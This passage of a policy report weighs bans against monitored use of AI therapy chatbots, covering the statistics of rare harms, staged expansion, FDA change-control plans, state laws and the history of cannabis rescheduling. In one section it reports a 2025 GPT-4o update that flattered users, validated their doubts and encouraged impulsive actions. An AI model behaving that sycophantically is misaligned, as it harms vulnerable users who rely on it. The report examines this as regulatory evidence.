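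A bigger sample makes the estimate more precise, but it doesn't remove the bias from who uses the app and how much. Chance alone would rarely move a total of 1,400 deaths by more than about 75, so 140 extra deaths would stand out. But the same excess would appear if the app had no effect and its users were already 10% more likely than average to die by suicide. The risk among people who seek out a therapy app is probably even higher. Comparing heavy users with light users doesn't help much, because people may use the app more when they feel worse.

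Companies could remove much of the bias in monitoring data through random assignment. They often release a new version to some users before others. If a company chose those users at random, it could compare later crises and symptom scores between the two versions. This would show which version was safer, but not whether either was better than having no chatbot. To learn that, a company could give out free subscriptions by lottery and follow winners and losers. Allowing the use makes such studies easy to run on a large scale, and a regulator could require them as a condition of staying on the market.

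### Exposure before knowledge

Supporters of a ban object that monitoring detects harm only after people have suffered it. An episode at OpenAI supports this objection but also shows why monitoring is useful. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o so eager to please that it validated users' doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the company's tests and a small trial with users had looked good, although some expert testers thought the model's behavior slightly off. Users noticed the problem once the update reached everyone, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days, but by then the model was available to hundreds of millions of people.

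The fault was also easy to notice. A chatbot that slowly made people dependent, or gave them a reason to keep putting off a doctor's appointment, would not cause a sudden wave of complaints. The harm might take years to detect, and users would be exposed to it throughout.

The second objection is that the companies hold the data. A company that finds a worrying pattern has reason to call for more research and keep selling, as Casper and colleagues say tobacco companies did. The figures companies choose to release will tend to be favorable, as will the test results they choose to release.

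It is also hard to withdraw a product that people love. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users protested that they had lost a companion. The company restored it for paying customers within days and did not retire it from ChatGPT until February 2026. A state that discovered a problem with a popular therapy chatbot would face the same protests from people who were, on average, more vulnerable, and would have to consider that suddenly losing the chatbot might hurt them.

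Mandatory reporting would do the most to answer the objection about data. Federal rules already require makers of medical devices to report a death or serious injury that their product may have contributed to, generally within 30 days of learning of it. A similar rule for chatbots, which also required user counts and penalized companies for hiding cases, would stop companies from publishing only favorable data. The rule could discourage companies from searching their logs carefully, since those that do will find more incidents to report. Auditors could correct for this by checking a random sample of conversations from every company.

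Reporting would do less to limit exposure to harm, because it can speed up the response only after some people have been injured. A state could reduce the number injured by limiting growth, for example by allowing a new therapy chatbot 10,000 users until the company had reported on them, then 100,000. Reporting alone would help least with withdrawing a harmful product. For that, a state would need to announce beforehand the rate of harm at which it would take a product off the market, and require each company to plan how it would transfer its clients to other care.

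A state can ban some AI products and require reporting on others. Illinois could keep its ban on therapy products and still require the makers of general chatbots to report how many residents show signs of crisis, how the chatbot responds, and what serious incidents follow. Residents are already exposed to general chatbots, so the objection that allowing a product exposes people before its risks are known is no reason to leave these chatbots unmonitored.

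## What small supervised studies can show about rare harms

Supporters of trials and sandboxes expect the results to guide decisions about general use. A popular chatbot may have millions of users, but the Therabot trial first gave its chatbot to 106 people, and Utah can end full review for a group of drugs after 250 filled prescriptions. Whether studies this small are enough depends on how rare the harm is and how closely the study resembles ordinary use.

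### When a study finds no harm

Suppose everyone who uses a system has the same chance *p* of suffering a certain harm, and one person's outcome doesn't affect another's. The chance that one person escapes harm is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all *n* people in a study escape is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If nobody is harmed, researchers can rule out any value of *p* so high that this result would have had less than a 5% chance. The highest rate they can't rule out is the one that satisfies

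(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If a harm occurs in none of *n* people, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/*n*.

For 250 cases the limit is 3/250, or 1.2%. The true rate could be anywhere from zero to that limit, which would mean 12,000 people harmed among a million users. To rule out a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 people, a study would need about 30,000 people, none of them harmed. The table also gives the chance that a study would miss a harm affecting 1 in 1,000.

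| People in the study, none harmed | Upper limit on the rate | Chance of seeing no cases if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 106 | 2.8% | 90% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 78% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 29% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | Almost none |

The same arithmetic applies to laboratory tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model that gives a harmful reply to 1 prompt in 1,000 has a 73% chance of getting through a well-known set of 313 prompts without giving one. Even a perfect score on the largest set it reviewed, with 2,100 prompts, leaves an upper limit of 0.14% on the rate of harmful replies. Developers can get a more precise estimate fairly cheaply by running more prompts, but researchers can't recruit more patients so easily.

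A result of zero also depends on how hard the researchers looked. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who review medical studies, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients took part and for how long. If researchers detect only half of the harm that occurs, the upper limit doubles to 6/*n*. This matters in Utah, where Doctronic only has to report harm it becomes aware of.

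Statistics can't settle whether a limit of 1.2% is low enough. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a way to certify AI systems, treats the acceptable failure rate as a value judgment that the authority must make before testing starts. Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours came from decades of expert deliberation. A state might accept a 1.2% limit on rashes from an acne cream but not on suicide attempts after using a chatbot. Supporters of AI therapy can point out that many drugs go on sale after trials in only a few thousand people, so requiring 30,000 would be stricter than usual. Supporters of a ban can reply that most new drugs reach patients through a doctor, and that drug makers must report serious side effects.

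### When the harm also happens without AI

The rule of three is most useful for harms that would hardly ever occur without the system. Suicide attempts and hospital visits also occur without it, so a large enough study will almost always find some. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* studied an inhaled painkiller that might damage the liver. If none of 1,250 patients had liver problems, the upper limit would have been 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected a few liver problems whichever painkiller patients received, so they added comparison groups.

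A comparison needs many more people. If *p*₁ is the rate of harm without the system and *p*₂ is the rate with it, the number needed in each group is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, so halving that difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

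Suppose a chatbot doubles the rate of some harm from 1 to 2 per 1,000. The formula gives 7.84 × 0.002995 / 0.000001, or about 23,500 people in each group and 47,000 in total. In a trial with only 250 people in each group, the expected number of cases would be 0.5 among the chatbot users and 0.25 among the others, and there would be a 47% chance of seeing no cases in either group.

Studying deaths requires even larger trials. The annual US suicide rate is about 14 per 100,000, so a trial would have to follow about 168,000 people in each group for a year to detect a doubling. Detecting a 10% increase would take nearly 12 million in each group. No IRB-approved trial of a chatbot will be that large, so a state that wants direct evidence about suicide deaths will have to get it from general use.

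### How many miles it takes to prove a car safe

The best-known calculation of this kind, in Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), estimates how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. Crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the rule of three, driverless cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years.

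However, the cars will sometimes crash, and the public may want them to be safer than human drivers. If their true death rate were 20% lower, a study would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing this, which would take the same fleet about 500 years. Google's test cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, had driven only about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe by test-driving them before release. They recommended pilot programs, along with rules designed to change as evidence came in.

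For injuries, accumulated driving has since largely answered the question. Kalra and Paddock estimated that demonstrating a 20% reduction in injuries would take 161 million miles, but a larger reduction takes fewer miles to detect. Waymo's reduction was large enough for Teoh and colleagues to detect in about 50 million miles. Waymo has now driven more than 271 million miles, mostly because it runs a public taxi service with far more than 100 cars.

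Waymo's cars have driven close to 275 million miles, the target for evidence about deaths. But that target assumes no deaths, and Waymo's cars have been involved in at least one fatal crash, though a speeding human driver caused it. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, showing that driverless cars had halved the death rate would take about 1.1 billion miles, roughly four times what Waymo has driven.

This history supports those who want to allow a use and monitor it, because the evidence came only after some cities had let the cars operate without proof of safety. But Waymo also started with drivers behind the wheel and expanded one city at a time. A chatbot could reach 30,000 users far more quickly than a fleet could drive 275 million miles, so sample size is a smaller obstacle for chatbots. Their harms are harder to count, though, because a crash leaves a damaged car and usually a report, while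 a client who gets worse may stop opening the app.

### What more participants would not fix

Supervision biases the results of a study of any size, because it prevents some of the harms that the study is trying to count. Suppose an unsupervised chatbot would seriously harm 1 in 500 users, and staff stop nine out of ten of these harms. The study would find a rate of 1 in 5,000. Enrolling ten times as many people would make that estimate more precise, but the rate without supervision would still be ten times higher.

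Researchers can recover some of the missing information by analyzing the interventions. Kalra and Paddock describe how engineers can work out whether a driverless car would have crashed if its safety driver hadn't taken over. In a therapy trial, independent clinicians could read each conversation up to the moment when staff stepped in, then judge how it would probably have gone. This would involve more guesswork, because a person's next decision is harder to predict than a car's path. Still, researchers can learn more about unsupervised use from the 28 interventions in the Therabot trial than from a count of the harms that staff failed to prevent.

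Volunteers also differ from later users. *Engaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)-based chatbots in digital health*, a systematic review, found that studies often enrolled small, similar groups of people from particular places. This can greatly distort a safety estimate. Suppose a harm affects 1 in 10,000 of the people a trial admits but 1 in 100 of those it screens out, and the second group makes up 5% of the people who would use the product. The overall rate would be about 6 in 10,000, six times the rate in the trial. Researchers can adjust for having too few people from a group only if they enrolled some of its members.

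A study can end before slow harms appear. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* reports a careful trial of Woebot, a mental health chatbot, in which 81 people used a version with generative AI and 79 used one that followed fixed rules. Comparing the two versions isolates the effect of the generative AI much better than a waiting list would, but the trial lasted two weeks and had no follow-up. The study in *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* also lasted two weeks for each of its three groups of participants, and it had no comparison group.

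Two weeks is too short to find out whether people come to depend on a chatbot, see their friends less or put off getting treatment. Adding participants doesn't help. A study of 26,000 people for two weeks and a study of 1,000 people for a year both cover 1,000 years of use in total, but only the year-long study can show what happens in the sixth month.

### Models that change before the results appear

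*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) examined 11,628 medical papers on language models to see how old the models were at publication. The median randomized trial had tested a model released 21 months before publication, compared with three months for the median preprint, a paper released before peer review. About 62% of the trials had tested a model family whose developer had stopped releasing new versions. Only half identified the version precisely enough for a reader to know what researchers had tested.

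Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the lag mostly to the choice of model rather than to the slow pace of trials. Among papers about model families still in development, trials were no further behind than other studies. If they are right, researchers could largely solve the problem by choosing the newest model when they register the trial. The evidence is thin, because it comes from 22 trials. The analysis also seems to date a model by its family's latest release, so a trial of an old version could look up to date as long as the developer kept updating the family.

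A newer model is not reliably safer. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* put the same 12 cases to three chatbots in April 2024 and March 2025. Gemini changed its answer in seven cases, Copilot in five and ChatGPT in four. Some new answers were closer to medical guidelines and others were further from them. A company may also update a model during a study without telling anyone. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) recommends models with downloadable weights because researchers can keep running exactly the same version. The company can still sell a different version after the study.

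### Carrying evidence over to a new version

The simplest policy is to treat every important change as a new product. *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (2026) takes this approach to TrialGPT 2.0, which matches patients with clinical trials. The paper recommends that hospitals validate the system again after any substantive change to its model, instructions or sources. That works for a tool that hospitals can check against past cases in a few days. If every update to a therapy chatbot required a new eight-week trial, the company would have to stop improving the chatbot or keep selling versions it hadn't tested.

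The FDA has a compromise called a *predetermined change control plan*. According to *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a company applying to sell an AI device can describe the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and how they could affect patients. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. In the December 2024 version, the FDA recommended that a plan cover only a limited number of specific changes that the company can verify. A significant change outside the plan would probably need a new application.

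Such a plan would suit EAGLE, the lung cancer system. Its developer could promise to retrain it on more images and release the new version only if its accuracy on fresh samples, checked by genetic sequencing, stayed above a stated level. The plan would suit a therapy chatbot much less well, because the most important change is usually a new underlying model from another company, and the chatbot's maker can't describe in advance how that model will behave. No quick test can show whether clients will still get better, so the plan would also have to rely on simulated patients and expert grading.

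Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025 had one of these plans.

In its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA asked for ideas about chatbots and similar products. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), one question is how a device maker should detect and evaluate changes to another company's model. Another is whether the agency could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for stronger monitoring afterward, such as regular retesting and clinicians' review of sample conversations. Developers of the underlying models could also give the agency confidential information about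 them. But the agency still expects the device maker to evaluate the finished product, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

None of this is policy yet, and Covington thinks formal rules could be years away. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the agency has offered before to accept less certainty in exchange for monitoring, but in her experience has been reluctant to do so.

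*Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) proposes a statistical solution, a trial design called BRIDGE. Researchers run the new model on the records of patients from an earlier model's trial. Where the two models give the same output, the patient would have received the same care, so the old result still counts. They then recruit new patients only for cases where the models disagree. If two versions of a suicide-risk alarm agree on 90% of clients, this could save most of the cost of a second trial. It would save almost nothing for a chatbot, because two versions will hardly ever write the same reply.

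*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) addresses how the risk of approving a bad update builds up over many updates. If a company tests 20 bad updates, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The paper's method freezes each update before testing it on newly simulated data and limits the chance of ever approving a bad one. It is designed for AI systems that analyze data, where developers can simulate the relevant situations well. Simulated patients are not yet realistic enough for a state to rely on such a guarantee for therapy.

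The approach that would transfer best to therapy comes from education. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) recommends that teachers run many small randomized trials, measuring the same main outcomes in each and recording which version of the software students used. No single trial is conclusive, but together they can show whether the benefit persists as the software changes. A therapy company could likewise run a short trial after each major update. This would give a state reasonably current evidence about average benefit, but still very little about rare harms.

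### Getting more out of small studies

Supporters of small studies can treat a good result in 250 cases as permission for a larger study, without claiming that it proves the product safe. In *staged expansion*, a regulator raises the number of users in steps and allows each step only if the last one went well. The table shows a plan with three stages, for a harm that would hardly ever occur without the system.

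| New users | Upper limit if nobody is harmed | Expected cases if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 0.3 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 3 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 30 |

If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, there is a 95% chance of at least one case among the 3,000 users in the middle stage, and the regulator could stop the expansion after about three people had been harmed. An immediate release to a million users would harm about 1,000. Staged expansion therefore limits how many people are harmed before the problem is found, but it doesn't reduce the number of users needed to find it. If the company changes the product much during the expansion, results from the earlier stages will no longer count. By the last stage, the product should have only as much supervision as the company intends to keep, so that the results apply to normal use.

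Pooling trials is another way to reach a larger number of participants. If thirty trials with 100 chatbot users each found no cases of a harm, the combined upper limit on its rate would be 0.1%. Some common methods of combining results ignore trials with no cases in either group, so researchers must take care to include them. *Measuring the impact of zero-cases studies in evidence synthesis practice* suggests adding up to three imaginary cases to each group in these trials, then recalculating the combined result to see how much the trials affect it.

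Pooling assumes that the trials tested much the same thing. Zhang (2026), in *Same Name, Moving Target*, criticized a review of language models in mental health care for combining studies of "GPT-4", a name that covered several versions. GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers had fallen from 84% to 51% between two versions released three months apart. Johnson, Leung and Chan (2026), in *Authors’ Reply*, accepted that versions differ but noted that treatments in medical reviews are rarely identical either. They had also recorded the version and test date where the original studies gave them. Both points are fair. Two therapists trained in the same method also differ, but readers can allow for differences between model versions only if each trial reports the version it used.

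Researchers can also count *intermediate outcomes*, events that are more common than the harm and may lead to it. By the earlier formula, detecting a rise in dangerous replies from 10 to 20 per 1,000 users takes about 2,300 people in each group, a tenth of the number needed for a harm ten times as rare. Similarly, Kalra and Paddock found that showing a 20% improvement in car safety would take 65 million miles of driving for reported crashes, compared with 11 billion for deaths.

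The drawback of intermediate outcomes, such as dangerous replies, is that nobody knows how many of them lead to one injury. In workplace safety, Herbert Heinrich proposed in the last century that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 near misses. *Quality indicators for ICU*, a set of guidelines for intensive care, points out that people came to call this ratio a law although it was only an estimate. Intermediate outcomes are still useful for comparing two versions of a chatbot or deciding when to look more closely. But they can mislead, because a company could eliminate openly dangerous replies while making its chatbot harder to give up.

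Continued monitoring can catch what earlier stages missed, provided that the regulator decides in advance when to stop. Suppose a state will tolerate 1 case of serious harm per 1,000 users. At that rate, it would expect three cases during the stage with 3,000 users, and it could suspend the product if a seventh occurs. A product that just meets the standard would have about a 3% chance of being suspended by chance, while one that was three times as dangerous would have a 79% chance of being suspended. A stricter rule, such as stopping at the fifth case, would catch more dangerous products but would also suspend more acceptable ones.

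The same stages can give some warning of slow harms. If the regulator keeps following the first 300 users, they will reach their sixth month of use before anyone else, and signs of dependence among them could delay the next expansion. This works only if the stages are months apart, so the company would have to accept slower growth. A group of 300 is also probably too small to reveal a problem that affects 1 in 1,000 users, though it is large enough to reveal one that affects 1 in 20.

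## Whether evidence gathered under a ban can end it

Good studies improve a state's decisions only if officials are prepared to act on them. If Illinois would keep its ban on AI therapy even after ten excellent trials, doctors and companies might still learn from them, but the trials would not improve the state's decision. Economists call the improvement that a study brings to a decision the study's *value of information*.

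### What a study is worth to the state that runs it

Take an invented legislature that thinks there is a 40% chance that AI therapy does more good than harm. It puts that good at +100, on a scale that counts lives, suffering and money together. It sees a 60% chance that AI therapy does more harm, which it puts at −150. Banning the therapy counts as 0. On average, allowing it is worth

0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × (−150) = 40 − 90 = −50

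so the legislature is right to ban it.

Suppose a study would reveal the truth with certainty, and running it would set the state back 5, including any harm to participants. There is a 40% chance that the result is favorable, in which case the legislature lifts the ban and the state gains 100. Otherwise the ban stays and the state gains nothing. The expected gain is 40, or 35 after subtracting the 5 for the study. If the law provides no way to lift the ban, the ban stays whatever the study finds, and the state loses 5.

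Real studies are sometimes wrong. If a study is right 80% of the time, whether the therapy is good or bad, the legislature has a 32% chance of lifting the ban correctly and a 12% chance of lifting it by mistake. The expected value is 32 − 18 = 14, or 9 after subtracting the cost.

| Study, costing 5 | Value if a good result lifts the ban | Value if it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | +35 | −5 |
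| Right 80% of the time | +9 | −5 |
| Right 70% of the time | −4 | −5 |

The last row shows that a state can have a good reason to ignore a study. For this legislature, allowing the therapy is better than banning it only if the legislature is more than 60% sure that the therapy is good. Even a favorable result can't make it that sure if the study is right less than about 69% of the time, so the legislature has no reason to use such a study, even a free one.

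Legislatures rarely promise to act on a study's result, but a study can be worth paying for without such a promise. The perfect study breaks even if a favorable result has a 12.5% chance of leading the legislature to lift the ban, and the study that is right 80% of the time breaks even at about 36%.

These figures leave out what other states might learn. Suppose a neighbor puts the chance of benefit at 70% and therefore allows AI therapy, which is worth 25 to it on average. The perfect study would raise that to 70, because the neighbor would ban the therapy if the study found it harmful. The neighbor would gain 45 from a study that the first state paid for and that put the first state's residents at risk.

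### What the laws say about good results

A state that doesn't want to judge trials itself can make FDA clearance the condition for lifting its ban. Vermont's law comes close to this. It lets mental health professionals use AI tools that comply with federal health privacy law, as long as the professional reviews and approves the services. It also permits software that the FDA has authorized, cleared or approved, if a professional prescribes or recommends it. A company with good trials could use them to seek FDA clearance and then reach Vermont patients through their clinicians, without any change in state law.

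A cleared chatbot still couldn't offer therapy directly to the public, because the ban on companies has no exception for cleared products. The clause is also unclear about how much a clinician must do. The chatbot could work alone if prescribing it satisfies the clinician's duty to review and approve services, but not if that duty covers everything it tells a patient.

The report due from Vermont's Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council by January 15, 2027 may not settle these points. It covers how professionals use AI, so the council could skip the question of whether companies should be able to offer AI therapy themselves. The act also doesn't require the legislature to respond to the report.

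Colorado's clause looks similar but has nearly the opposite effect. It exempts technology that delivers behavioral health interventions if the FDA has authorized it or has decided not to enforce its rules against it. But the product must not "diagnose or treat mental health disorders", and it must tell users that it is no substitute for clinical care. So a company that proves its chatbot treats depression, and gets it cleared for that purpose, can't use the exemption. The exemption can cover a chatbot that only teaches breathing exercises, although a separate clause on wellness tools would probably have covered it anyway.

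Illinois has no clause of either kind, and HB5003, the failed bill to exempt research there, would not have added one. Because of that gap, ATA Action objected that patients would lose access to software once the FDA had cleared it. The lobby's members include companies that make such software, so it had a commercial interest in changing the bill, but its objection is sound. Under HB5003, Illinois would have accepted the risks of research without any procedure for using the results, like the state in the example that gives up 5 and learns something it can't use.

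ATA Action's preferred proposal was to exempt any AI system that the FDA had approved, authorized, certified or cleared. Its alternative, modeled on the California bill that Governor Newsom later vetoed, would have allowed companies to offer therapy that a licensed professional conducted, ordered or prescribed. It would also have allowed professionals to let a cleared product talk to clients.

The table shows what would happen if the FDA cleared a chatbot to treat depression.

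| State | Effect of clearance |
|---|---|
| Vermont | Professionals could prescribe or recommend the chatbot; the company still couldn't offer it directly to the public |
| Colorado | None under the FDA clause, because the chatbot treats a disorder; a professional would still have to take part in real time |
| Illinois | None |
| Illinois, with ATA Action's first amendment | The ban would no longer apply to the chatbot |

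A state that relies on the FDA also accepts the agency's view of how much uncertainty is tolerable, and that view may change. The agency also doesn't consider therapists' jobs or whether patients are owed a human therapist. A legislature that passed its ban partly for those reasons might not want FDA clearance to end it.

### Whether the FDA has cleared an AI therapist

Apparently the FDA had not cleared any generative AI therapy product by September 2026. The agency has authorized more than 1,200 devices that use AI, but none for mental health, according to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, a law firm note written after June 2026. Orrick's *FDA’s Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression* (2025) notes that the FDA has approved apps that deliver cognitive behavioral therapy without generative AI.

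Steptoe's title refers to UpDoc's diabetes app, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. In the app, a language model talks to patients about their insulin, but a fixed algorithm calculates the dose under a plan their doctor has set. That separation would be hard to copy in therapy, because the conversation is the treatment.

Limbic sells an AI therapy product called Unpacked with the FDA's knowledge but without its authorization. *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026), an article by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, describes the product. Under an FDA pilot called TEMPO, Limbic can sell the service first and use the data it collects to apply for authorization later. Patients with depression who are covered by Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older people, can call an AI voice agent for 20-minute sessions. Limbic's clinicians supervise every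 patient, receive safety alerts and can take over the treatment. The service excludes people with suicidal thoughts, psychotic disorders, dementia or eating disorders.

Limbic's best published evidence comes from a randomized study of 227 volunteers. Each had one session with a human therapist, a general language model, or a model running inside Limbic's own safety and reasoning software. Clinicians rated the transcripts without knowing who or what had conducted the sessions. Limbic's system averaged 4.5 on a standard scale of therapists' skill, compared with 3.2 for the general models, and it also outscored the human therapists. As Innolitics notes, the scale measures how competent a session appears from its transcript, not whether anyone recovers.

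The pilot could give the FDA the data for its first clearance of an AI therapist. Illinois will probably contribute none of that data, because its act bans even supervised AI therapy. Clearing a supervised service also wouldn't establish that an unsupervised one should be cleared. The FDA said at a meeting of its outside advisers in November 2025 that its judgment depends on whether a product works alone or alongside other care, whether patients need a prescription, and how involved clinicians are.

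### How cannabis research got stuck

American cannabis law included a condition for lifting the ban from the start, but the deadlock still lasted for decades. The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five schedules. Congress put marijuana in Schedule I, the strictest, which is for drugs with a high potential for abuse, no "currently accepted medical use" and no accepted safety under medical supervision. Officials can move a drug to another schedule if the evidence shows that it belongs there.

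In 1972, campaigners asked federal officials to move marijuana out of Schedule I. According to the Department of Justice's *Questions Related to the Potential Rescheduling of Marijuana* (2024), officials refused three times, and each time a federal appeals court sent the case back for more analysis. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) refused again in 1989. Its criteria for accepted medical use included general availability of the drug and recognition of its use by a substantial share of doctors. In 1991 the court ruled that a Schedule I drug could not logically meet such conditions. The law forbids doctors to prescribe these drugs, so they can hardly adopt them.

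The DEA then wrote a new test with five parts. The drug needed known and reproducible chemistry, adequate safety studies, well-controlled studies proving that it worked, acceptance by qualified experts, and widely available scientific evidence. The court upheld this test in 1994 because a Schedule I drug could in principle pass it. The DEA used the test to reject further petitions in 2001, 2011 and 2016.

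Passing the test was much harder in practice, because Schedule I status made the required studies difficult to run. The National Academies' *Challenges and Barriers in Conducting Cannabis Research* (2017) describes the obstacles. A researcher needed the FDA to review the study, the DEA to register it and an IRB to approve it, and some states also required permission from a state body. The cannabis had to be kept in a safe, a steel cabinet or a vault. Some researchers reportedly gave up on applying for grants.

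Researchers who persisted had to use cannabis from the University of Mississippi, the only research supplier since 1968. Its product was often weaker than what patients bought from dispensaries, and sometimes years old. Edibles and concentrates were not commonly available. Even a well-run trial could therefore provide little evidence about the products people were using. A state that limits AI therapy research to a few approved systems could create the same problem if patients elsewhere are using newer ones.

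### What broke the cannabis deadlock

Most of the evidence that changed the federal government's position on marijuana came from use that federal law still prohibited. California legalized medical marijuana in 1996, and 37 other states had followed by 2024. Starting in fiscal year 2015, Congress barred the Department of Justice from spending money to stop the state programs. By 2023, more than 30,000 health care practitioners had authority to recommend marijuana, and the programs had over six million registered patients.

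The Department of Health and Human Services used this experience to propose a different test that year. The drug would pass if licensed practitioners had widespread experience with it under state programs and there was "some credible scientific support" for at least one of its medical uses. The department found such support for treating pain, loss of appetite caused by illness, and nausea and vomiting. In April 2024 lawyers at the Department of Justice concluded that passing this test was enough and that the DEA's approach was "impermissibly narrow".

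The new test has weaknesses. Wide use shows that practitioners accept a drug but doesn't show that it works. The health department acknowledged that no professional medical organization recommended marijuana and that one recommended against it. The DEA complained that the test gave too much weight to states' decisions. Kreit (2026), in *How Marijuana Rescheduling Could Transform the Controlled Substances Act*, describes "a significant divide" within the federal government over how to read the law.

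In April 2026, 54 years after the first petition, the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, moved part of the marijuana market to the less restrictive Schedule III. The order, the Drug Enforcement Administration's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026), covers marijuana sold under a state medical license and any FDA-approved product that contains marijuana. Blanche relied on a power to carry out drug treaties, which let him act without the scientific findings usually required by the evidence test that people had argued about for half a century. He still chose the schedule that best matched the health department's findings.

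Other marijuana remains in Schedule I. Research has become somewhat easier because scientists can now obtain marijuana from state-licensed suppliers without breaking federal drug law. But special registration rules for marijuana research still apply, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana* (2026).

The government held hearings in the summer of 2026 on moving the rest, and the Drug Enforcement Administration's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking (NPRM)* (2026) lists 11 days of transcripts. In October the judge refused to reopen the hearings for testimony about a watchdog's criticism of how agencies schedule drugs, according to *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing* (2026) by NORML, a group that campaigns for legalization. Both sides had filed their final briefs by November 6, and the judge had yet to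 make his recommendation (Angell, *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing*, 2026).

### Where the comparison with cannabis fails

Evidence about AI therapy should accumulate much faster than it did for marijuana. The federal marijuana ban covered the whole country and carried prison sentences, while the AI therapy bans cover a handful of states, and Illinois punishes violations with civil penalties. Companies can openly sell and study their products almost everywhere else.

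Evidence about a banned AI use may go out of date much faster than evidence about a banned drug. Marijuana has grown stronger over the years, but a 1990s study of pain relief still concerns roughly the same drug. A study of a 2024 chatbot concerns software that its maker may already have withdrawn. A newly released chatbot is also more like a new drug than like marijuana, which practitioners had long experience with. The Department of Justice accepted weaker trial evidence for marijuana because of that experience, and noted that "a new and untried drug" might have to meet a higher standard.

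State marijuana programs also registered their patients and involved a practitioner in each case. People who confide in ChatGPT don't register, and usually no clinician knows they're doing it. Millions of them could use chatbots for years without producing the kind of experience that the health department relied on. Supervised services such as Limbic's would come closer to producing it.

The Illinois ban is in one respect harder to end than a ban under the Controlled Substances Act. That act sets criteria, and campaigners could sue the DEA for misapplying them, which is how they got rid of the impossible test in 1991. In Illinois, a company with excellent results could only ask the legislature to change the law.

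### Who pays for a trial of a product nobody can sell

A company compares the cost of a trial with what a good result would earn. Suppose a trial would cost $4 million, has a 40% chance of success, and would open a state market worth $20 million in profit if the ban were lifted. If success is sure to lift the ban, the trial is worth 0.4 × 20 = $8 million on average, and the company should run it. If the company thinks a good result has only a 25% chance of lifting the ban, the trial is worth 0.4 × 0.25 × 20 = $2 million on average, which is less than it costs.

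As long as most states have no ban, companies still have reason to run trials, because they want FDA clearance and want to win customers and insurers in those states. States with bans can read the results for free. Relying on other states' trials works less well with each new ban, and it gives companies no reason to study questions that matter only to states with bans, such as whether former users of a therapy app are worse off without it.

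Even if a state sets a clear condition for lifting its ban, it could discourage research by applying that condition too broadly. If one company's successful trial lifted the ban for every chatbot, its competitors could enter the same market without paying for a trial, so each company would prefer to wait for another to run one. The state could avoid this by permitting only the product that passed. This would also be safer, because a trial of one chatbot provides little evidence about the others.

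When companies won't pay for a trial, a state could fund one at a university or contribute to one that several states run together. Public money would suit questions that no company wants answered, such as whether a free workbook does as well as a chatbot.

The choice of funder can affect what gets studied, as cannabis research again shows. The National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA), whose mission concerns drug use and addiction, provided 59% of the National Institutes of Health's spending on cannabinoid research in 2015. Only 16.5% of NIDA's cannabinoid money went to studies of possible treatments. An agency that exists to prevent harm from AI might similarly pay for many studies of dangerous replies and few of whether patients recover. A state needs both kinds of study to decide whether to lift its ban.

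### How a legislature could commit itself in advance

An expiry date is one way to let evidence affect whether a ban continues. If the ban ends after, say, five years unless the legislature renews it, its supporters have to make their case again with the evidence available by then. HB5003 put the expiry date on the wrong provision, because its research exemption would have expired while the ban continued.

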